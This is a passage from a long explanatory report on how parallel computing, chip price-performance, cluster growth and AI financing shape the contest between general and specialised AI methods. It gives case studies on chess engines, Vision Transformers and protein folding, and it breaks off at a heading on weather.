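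Mixture-of-experts models also tolerate large batches for a simpler reason. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes on average only about 3% of the batch, or about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still process the whole batch.

The newer optimisers Muon and SOAP are harder to divide across chips than AdamW, because they need a layer's whole table of numbers, while AdamW can work on any fragment of it. Khona and colleagues therefore assigned whole layers to different GPUs to update, and sent the results back while the next step was running.

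### Why Transformers divide better than recurrent networks

A recurrent network needs its running summary of the first 999 tokens before it can compute its summary of the first 1,000. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 4,096 updates in a row, no matter how many chips are available.

During training the whole text is already known, so a Transformer can use attention to compare all the tokens at once instead of keeping a running summary. A mask hides later tokens from each position, so the model can make all its predictions at the same time without using the tokens it has to predict. Its layers still have to run in order, so a Transformer with 32 layers needs 32 rounds of calculation, where the recurrent network needs more than 4,000.

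A recurrent network can keep a chip busy by processing many texts side by side, but this enlarges the batch, and the critical batch size limits how far this is worth doing. A Transformer can do much of the work within each text in parallel, so it can fill many chips without so large a batch. Separately, a Transformer needs fewer FLOP, an advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found grows with scale.

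A Transformer mostly loses this advantage when it generates text. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can process a question all at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time, as a recurrent network does.

The newer recurrent layers get round the problem with a simpler update. If h is the summary, their rule has the form

h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t)

where a and b depend on the current token but not on the summary. Substituting one update into the next gives

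h(t) = a(t)·a(t−1)·h(t−2) + a(t)·b(t−1) + b(t)

which has the same form as a single update, only it covers two tokens. A chip can therefore combine neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 4,096 tokens this takes about 12 rounds instead of 4,096. The older networks passed the summary through a nonlinear function at every token, and updates of that kind don't generally combine like this.

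### Work that divides almost freely

Engineers call a calculation "embarrassingly parallel" if it splits into completely independent pieces, with almost no part that must run in order. Lecture slides from TU Delft note that such calculations can scale to a very large number of processors.

Learning from simulated experience can divide well across many processors. *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution* (Clune, Stanley and Such, 2018) describes a method from Uber's research group that trains neural networks to play Atari games by testing a population of them and breeding from the best. Training took an hour on 720 processor cores and would take 16 hours on a 48-core desktop. If the work divided perfectly, the desktop would take 15 hours, so spreading the work across more cores loses almost no efficiency.

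The group then moved the networks onto the desktop's GPUs, which cut the time to about four hours. The games still ran on ordinary processor cores and couldn't keep up with the GPUs, so the programmers had to rewrite the simulators to run about three times faster. Amdahl's point applies here on a desktop, because once the networks ran quickly, the games limited the overall speed.

Self-play in Go or chess has the same structure. A thousand machines can play a thousand games without exchanging anything. However, the rounds of games have to run in order, because the program must learn from one round to play better in the next, and the critical batch size limits how many games are worth playing in each. This limit is high for complicated games. The Dota 2 program that McCandlish and colleagues studied learned from tens of thousands of simultaneous games, in batches of over a million moments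 of play.

Reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines across the internet generated the answers used to train a model called INTELLECT-2. They could use a copy of the model that was a few updates out of date, which gave each new version time to reach them. Generating answers used about four times as much compute as learning from them, so most of the work was easy to divide.

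A finished model can also make many attempts at one problem at the same time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, running 50 in parallel gives a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. This takes about as long as the slowest attempt and uses 50 times the compute of a single attempt. Reaching a 99% chance takes about 90 attempts.

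But someone or something has to recognise the right answer. A person who picks one of the 50 at random is still right only 5% of the time. A checker that rejects most wrong answers can still pass more wrong answers than right ones, because 50 attempts contain on average 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones. If the checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, most of the answers it passes are right, but if it passes 10% of the wrong ones, they outnumber the right ones by nearly two to one.

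The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate might instead mean that the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, in which case 50 attempts are no better than one. Real models presumably fall between these two cases.

Running many attempts in parallel helps most in fields that have a reliable test, such as formal mathematics or programming, where a bigger cluster can shorten the time needed to get a working system. In other fields, someone first has to build a simulator or checker, and adding chips doesn't do that by itself.

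Serving many users divides well across chips too, because one person's question rarely depends on another's. A company with ten times the chips can answer roughly ten times as many people, so this kind of parallel work matters most for how quickly a working system comes into wide use.

### Failures in long runs

In ordinary data-parallel training, every chip has to finish its share before any can continue, so one broken chip stops all the others. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 1,000 would stop about every nine hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about every five minutes.

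The share of time spent productively is somewhat higher than that in practice. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). More than 90% of the time was still productive. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs.

At 100,000 GPUs, the same approach was productive only 44% of the time. Failures came every 18 minutes, and restarting took up to 10, partly because reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The cluster had about three times as many GPUs as the 32,000-GPU job but would have done only about 1.4 times as much useful work.

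Salpekar and colleagues fixed most of this by restarting only the copy of the model that was using the broken GPU while the other copies kept running. The pause fell to 3 minutes and the productive share rose to 80%. They measured the pauses on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256, so that effect is less certain.

A chip can also return a wrong number without stopping the run or giving any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to values above 10 million, and the engineers had to work backwards to find the faulty server. Such problems, all from seven servers, interrupted the 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it was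 training Gemini.

Better chips can be less reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. Some failures can be fixed without replacing a part, though. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines cleared 22.7% of failures.

### Training across distant sites

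Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over a household internet connection. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging one set of four-byte gradients for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at 60 megabits per second. At that rate, its 235,000 training steps would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo avoids most of the traffic by letting the sites work alone for longer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps on its own data. The sites then average the changes to their copies and use that average as if it were a gradient to update the shared model. This cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports worse results as H grows.

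Training across more sites also makes the result worse. In figures that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight worsens it as much as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times the FLOP of a single cluster to reach the same result.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, adapts the method to handle failures as well. A coordinator collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. The model is divided into 24 pieces, and each group exchanges one piece per step, which spreads the traffic evenly. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so a chip failed every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the cluster used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop broken chips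 and continue.

That test simulated the chips but trained real models, reducing the batch to mimic each failure. Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on language and image tests as conventionally trained ones. This result looks better than Epoch AI's figures for eight sites. The Google team says the method compares more favourably as models get larger, which may explain part of the difference.

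Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. With ordinary data parallelism, each exchange of two-byte gradients over those links would have taken between one and three minutes.

Volunteers and small companies train models over the public internet. The compute they use is growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. But at the end of 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems can be solved but doubts that these groups can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

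Large companies have a different reason to spread a run across sites: getting enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

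## How fast chips and clusters improve, and what limits them

A developer who can divide training well across chips still has to get the chips. People often call the long improvement in computing "Moore's law", but they use the phrase for at least four things that grow at different speeds. The table takes the rate for a single GPU from Del Sozzo and colleagues and the rate for total compute from Epoch AI. Both groups have estimated calculation per dollar.

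| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | about 41% | about 2 years |
| 16-bit speed of one datacenter GPU | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Calculation per dollar (price-performance) | 41% to 49% | 1.7 to 2 years |
| Total computing power of new AI chips | about 150% | 9 months |

Sutton's argument depends on growth in calculation per dollar, which lets methods that can use more calculation improve without a larger budget. Transistor density matters only as one cause of cheaper calculation, and the speed of a single chip matters most for work that is hard to run in parallel. Total compute determines how soon general methods overtake their rivals in practice, but it grows fast mainly because companies keep spending more.

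### Why chips outran their transistors

Del Sozzo's team collected the peak speeds of 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. Their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, a rate that gives about 127-fold growth in ten years. Transistor counts that double every two years would grow only 32-fold in that time, so something other than extra transistors supplied the remaining factor of roughly four.

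Much of the improvement came from designing chips for the arithmetic that neural networks use. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and a year later it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A first-generation Tensor Core did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4 by 4 tables and add a third. Together the two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

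A chip maker can make that switch only once. At the average rate, speed grew about 6,000-fold over the 18 years. Without the tenfold jump, the remaining 600-fold growth is about 43% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years, close to Moore's law. This is a crude estimate, because later Tensor Cores kept getting larger, but it suggests that speed may grow more slowly than the average over the next decade.

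The newest GPUs also contain more silicon. A single piece had grown close to the largest size that chip-making machines can print, so since 2024 NVIDIA has joined several pieces into one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count each such GPU as one chip. The best GPU of the year drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, and launch prices for these top GPUs rose by about 23% a year.

Chips have improved much less at arithmetic that neural networks don't need. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips has fallen since 2022. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic. These uneven gains fit Hooker's view that progress in hardware helps some methods far more than others.

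### The memory gap

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory chips separate from its processor, which can only work on numbers that have reached it. Bandwidth is the rate at which numbers travel from memory to the processor. Memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Ten years at that pace gives about 8 times the bandwidth, against 127 times the arithmetic speed. For each number fetched, the later chip could therefore do about 17 times as many calculations as the earlier one.

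The effect on real speed depends on the job. Suppose one takes 100 seconds, with 61 spent on arithmetic and 39 on fetching data, which is roughly how the BERT layer in the first section divided its time. After ten years of these trends it would take

61 ÷ 127 + 39 ÷ 7.7 = 0.5 + 5.1 = 5.6 seconds

The job runs 18 times faster instead of 127 times, and fetching data takes up more than 90% of the time that remains.

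Developers reduce this problem by choosing calculations that reuse each number many times. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP but involves only 3n² numbers, so doubling n doubles the arithmetic per number fetched. Training multiplies large matrices, so it can keep a chip fairly busy.

Memory speed limits text generation. When serving a single user, a chip reads through the parameters for each new token and uses each one for just one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit parameters, that is one FLOP per byte read. An H100's memory delivers about 3.4 trillion bytes a second, so the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. If it serves 64 users together, it uses each parameter 64 times per read, which raises the figure to about 22%. But each conversation takes up its own memory, so memory size limits how many users can share a chip.

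The gap between growth in arithmetic and growth in memory bandwidth is even wider per dollar. By Del Sozzo's figures, a dollar buys about 41% more 16-bit arithmetic each year but only about 8% more memory bandwidth. Over ten years, that compounds to about 31 times the arithmetic and twice the bandwidth. A forecast based only on FLOP per dollar will therefore tend to overstate how fast large models get cheaper to run, unless chip designers find ways around the gap.

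Memory and the links between chips may be starting to catch up with computing power. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses a new index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. One year of data on a new index is thin evidence, but it runs against the long-run trend, in which memory and links have improved more slowly than FLOP/s.

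### Why lower precision runs out

Computers store each number in a fixed count of bits, and arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits needs smaller circuits. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed. It also halves the data the chip must fetch, which eases the memory gap.

NVIDIA's GPUs have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and now 4-bit ones. These three halvings account for about an eightfold gain in performance. Only two more are possible, because a number needs at least one bit. Accuracy will probably stop developers sooner, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and training generally tolerates rounding less well than inference does. Adoption is also slow. Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

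"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, counts these halvings as ordinary gains in speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate, and they consider it implausible that the halvings can continue.

### What a dollar buys

Not all buyers purchase the newest chip at its launch price, so Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It measured each chip's computing power as its peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress by itself.

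From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as they moved to NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates by chip were:

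| Chip | Maker | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | NVIDIA | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | NVIDIA | 1.8 | 15.5 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | NVIDIA | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The Amazon and Google chips look so good partly because Epoch AI priced them at what those companies pay their manufacturers, whereas NVIDIA's prices include its profit. Stronger competition could therefore bring a one-time drop in the price of compute by reducing that profit, even if chips didn't improve.

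Estimates of price-performance differ mostly because researchers count different things. Small differences in the yearly rate become large over a decade:

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years | 15-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI, low end | 36% | 2.3 years | 22-fold |
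| Epoch AI, central | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Epoch AI, high end | 66% | 1.4 years | 159-fold |

Del Sozzo's team used launch prices from 2007 to 2025 and did not adjust for inflation. Epoch AI's inflation adjustment adds about four percentage points. The rate for 32-bit numbers is lower because NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have supported them only since 2020. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit speed, and it leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Leaving these out may matter less than it seems, because their costs depend largely on power, and the 16-bit speed per watt of NVIDIA's best chips has grown by 55% a year.

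Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed budget buys 15 times as much computation after ten years, which is enough for Sutton's general point. But the date when a general method would overtake a specialised one depends heavily on the rate.

### How large clusters have become

The largest AI data centre in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements that the site has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is second, with the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic is third, with about 820,000.

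According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This figure is based on ten rough estimates from five sites, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two rates suggests that chips at the largest sites do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, and that the rest of the growth comes from building larger sites.

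A site isn't necessarily one cluster, because its owner can divide it among many jobs and customers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an earlier model from the company behind Colossus 2, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole of Colossus 2 could do that much 16-bit arithmetic in four days at peak speed, or in about twelve days at a third of that speed.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. These rates can't both last. If the largest training run used 1% of the world's new chips now, it would need all of them within seven years.

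Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer. Run times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027 and will then need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

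### Cheaper chips or more money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

If each dollar Anthropic spent bought 49% more computation every year, in line with Epoch AI's average, its fourfold annual growth in spending would increase its compute about sixfold a year (4 × 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips would account for 22% of that growth and extra spending for 78%. The same calculation for OpenAI attributes 27% to cheaper chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a separate check. The speed of the leading machines doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year, which leaves about 25% of the growth in speed to cheaper hardware.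 So roughly three quarters of the recent growth in frontier compute came from extra spending.

The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are rough because both companies rent much of their compute, and rents don't follow chip prices exactly. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a fairly large amount.

Anthropic's spending is now running at about $40 billion a year. If it kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. The largest cloud companies together expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). One company can hardly spend that much within two years unless AI revenue grows just as quickly. When spending growth slows, the growth of compute will fall back towards the rate in the fixed-budget column of the crossover example.

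### Memory, packaging and electricity

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, is the slowest-improving part of an AI chip and now also the most expensive. Epoch AI estimates that it makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* concludes that this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, held back production of AI chips in 2025, while the processors themselves did not.

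A threefold yearly rise in a leading lab's compute breaks down roughly into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from factories shifting capacity from phones and other devices to AI. The last factor has to shrink as AI's share of the most advanced production approaches 100%. Without it, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

Sites also need electricity. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks together have a capacity of about 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an empty plot of land cannot replace a site that already has a large power connection and permits. Anthropic therefore uses several developers at once instead of waiting for one to secure every site.

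Companies can partly get round the limits of the grid. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that the owner of the Colossus 2 site installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly. Even so, Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it thinks new sites in Iowa and elsewhere will bring the size of the largest site back to its trend.

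US export rules also keep the strongest chips from Chinese developers, so the price trends above don't apply to every buyer. In late 2024 a dollar spent on the H20, a weaker GPU that NVIDIA made for China, bought about a third of the peak performance that it bought in an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the rules the best chips had 23.6 times the performance of the permitted ones, and that a recent change in policy could cut this gap to 3.54 times. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

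### Whether the money will keep coming

Epoch AI concluded that, as of August 2026, finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on building clusters. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Most of the money went to a company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, for which the chip company Broadcom would cover losses if Anthropic stopped paying. They wanted 8.5% on a smaller part without that protection.

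Shares tied to AI then fell sharply in the autumn. This doesn't cancel loans already agreed, and lenders are due to pay out about $24 billion for Anthropic's TPUs by summer 2027. The next round of projects is more at risk. Broadcom's promise makes a loan safe only while Broadcom itself looks safe, and Broadcom gains from the same boom as the projects it backs. The largest cloud companies also have less room to spend. Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their business in the third quarter of 2026. A slowdown in 2028 now seems more likely than it did in the summer, although nobody yet knows whether lenders have changed their terms.

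### Whether demand can make compute dearer

Better chips don't necessarily make compute cheaper to rent. New factories and power lines take years to build, so in the short run buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply. Buyers will pay more for compute when they can earn more from it. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

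Accordingly, spot prices for renting a GPU at short notice rose during 2026 to more than 40% above their February low. Large customers who want security and many chips in one place pay more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price.

A 40% rise in rents can cancel most of a year's technical progress. If chips offer 49% more performance per dollar of purchase price, a customer paying the higher rents gets only about 6% more calculation for the same money.

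Rents could go much higher if models do more valuable work. If a model running on one H100 could replace an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, a company could afford up to about $28 an hour for that H100, many times the present price. The first buyers might pay that much, but the price would probably fall as more such models became available and chip makers expanded.

A chip shortage differs from the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Axios describes AI this way, with usage growing faster than costs fall. Under the paradox, compute still gets cheaper for everyone, whereas a shortage makes the same chip cost more than it did the year before.

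Using a language model can get cheaper even while chips get more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and a 40% rise in chip rents offsets little of that. Expensive compute is therefore unlikely to stop existing abilities from spreading widely. It does more harm to a small team that has to train its own model for a new field, because the team rents its chips and bids against companies whose models already earn money. If the fall in AI shares leads those companies to cancel orders, the team could find compute much cheaper within a year or two.

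## General and specialised methods compared as computing grows

Falling computing prices help general methods only if those methods outperform specialised ones once people can afford to run them at scale. A fair comparison has to consider what people built into each system, how much compute each used, which did better, and what happened afterwards. Later developments often change the conclusion, because the developers of the losing system can copy the winner.

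### One algorithm for chess, shogi and Go

Twenty years after Deep Blue, the strongest chess programs still worked much as it had. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the best, Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop. Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight that people and automatic tuning had set. It searched tens of millions of positions a second, using many shortcuts based on chess knowledge. For example, it assumed that a good move is always better than passing, so it abandoned a line of play early if a player would still be clearly winning after passing.

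The team, at DeepMind, replaced all this with a single neural network and a general search, and called the result AlphaZero. For each position the network produces p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The search tries out many lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules give a result z, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

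(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls v towards the actual result, and the other term pulls p towards π. A better network improves the next search, and a better search produces better training data.

DeepMind still built in the rules of each game, which AlphaZero needs to find legal moves and score finished games. It also kept a convolutional network, a design that suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. But it stopped using symmetry, as its earlier program AlphaGo Zero had done. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from each one. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forward, and AlphaZero doesn't use symmetry in any game, even Go.

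A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published the final results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Each game had its own network, but the settings were almost the same for all three.

| Game | Training time | Time to pass an earlier champion | Final match |
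|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | 91.2% of games won against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo of 2016) | 61% of games won against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's training took only hours because the games divide so well across chips. One TPU would have needed about five years to play the chess games and about 178 years to play the Go games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) gives the number of chess games as about 44 million. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told Scientific American that AlphaZero can learn its knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google’s 5,000 TPUs".

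AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish depended on the match conditions. In 2017, Stockfish had one minute per move and only 1 GB of memory for storing positions, and AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none. In 2018, DeepMind gave Stockfish 44 processor cores, as in the computer-chess championship, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero then won 15.5% of the games. It still won the match when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 cores and examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The hardware can't be matched exactly because Stockfish can't use TPUs.

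The Go result is weaker evidence than it looks. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had also trained for 700,000 steps, but it did not play the later version, which DeepMind trained for 3.1 million. AlphaZero also trained for 13 days and its opponent for three, though on different hardware. The match therefore shows that a general program could win without using the board's symmetry, though it may have needed more compute to do so.

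Once trained, general methods don't always need more hardware than specialised ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which had learned partly from human games, used 48 TPUs across many machines.

### How Stockfish recovered

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. AlphaZero scored 57.5% against Stockfish in 2018, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points.

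In August 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their search but added a small neural network to judge positions, an idea they took from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that over 60,000 fast games, the program with the network scored 63% against the same program with the hand-written evaluation, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

The network had to be quick enough for an ordinary processor. Its first layer adds together lists of numbers, one for each piece on the board. After a typical move, the program subtracts the list for the piece's old square and adds the one for its new square, which is much less work than adding up all the lists again. The network still halved Stockfish's speed, to a little over 50 million positions a second, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. AlphaZero's better evaluation of positions had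 come with a thousandfold loss of speed, and Stockfish gained much of the same benefit with a twofold loss.

Part of that judgement came from a general method. The first networks learned from the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions, so the hand-written rules probably influenced the networks that later replaced them. Stockfish 14, in 2021, also learned from billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether in 2024. By 2026 the developers of Stockfish 19 were training on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network.

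Stockfish has stayed ahead of its teacher, Leela. It has won the last 12 seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship, up to April 2026, with Leela runner-up in ten of them, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The margins are modest. Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in the 2025 final, and Leela finished a point ahead in another of the championship's events, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. Stockfish's run of titles also began a month before it adopted the network, when it beat Leela by 23 wins to 16 using its hand-written evaluation.

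By Sutton's argument, the general program should gain more as computers get faster. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaZero's play did improve more with extra thinking time than Stockfish's. But Leela did not pull ahead on the faster machines that followed, because Stockfish changed too. Stockfish's developers also used a great deal of compute. Neowin's *Stockfish 16 gets an even higher Elo rating* reports that they test each change on a network of computers that supports tens of thousands of processor cores.

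Stockfish's developers are still adding chess knowledge. The network in Stockfish 18 has extra inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, though it also removed some of the threat inputs as redundant. Each release was up to about 45 points stronger than the last, partly because of other changes. A larger network could presumably learn about threats without these inputs, but it would take longer to run, so the engine couldn't search as deeply in the time allowed. Built-in knowledge seems to remain useful longest where the compute for each decision is small and fixed, however cheap compute becomes overall.

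### Images

A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that this is usually true of photographs but not of QR codes, where the colour of one square does little to predict the colour of the next. Attention has no such assumption built in, so a Transformer has to learn from examples which parts of an image belong together.

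In 2020 a team at Google cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to an almost unmodified Transformer, as if they were words. The result, the Vision Transformer, depended on the amount of data:

| Training images | Vision Transformer compared with convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Worse |
| 14 million | About equal |
| 300 million | Better |

After training on 300 million labelled images, the largest Vision Transformer classified 88.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 87.5% for a strong convolutional network. It also took about a quarter of the compute to train, 2,500 TPU-core-days against 9,900. The general design's advantage depended on having those 300 million images, which Google had not released.

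Since then the two designs have borrowed from each other. Walton's work includes a Transformer that begins with a small convolution so that it can learn from small datasets, and others in which each patch attends only to nearby patches. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched Vision Transformers trained with similar compute. The Vision Transformer's better results in 2020 therefore seem to have come partly from better-tuned training. The assumption about neighbouring pixels helps a lot with a million images but seems to make little difference with billions. Transformers are still the usual choice for large models that handle text and images together, because the same design and software then work for both.

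### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was one of biology's hardest computing problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. Its designers built in knowledge of proteins and geometry. The program compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, since amino acids that change together are often in contact. It updates its estimates for three amino acids at a time, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. The part that places the atoms gives the same answer whichever way the molecule is turned. Training used 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, a tiny fraction of the computing used for AlphaZero.

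Later programs have less of this geometry built in. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped the part that handled rotation and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. In 2025, a team at Apple built SimpleFold, which came close to the best specialised programs using only ordinary Transformer layers and up to 3 billion parameters. But most of its nearly 9 million training examples were structures predicted by AlphaFold and other earlier programs. SimpleFold's designers did not have to build the geometry in because the training data already followed it.

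### Weather

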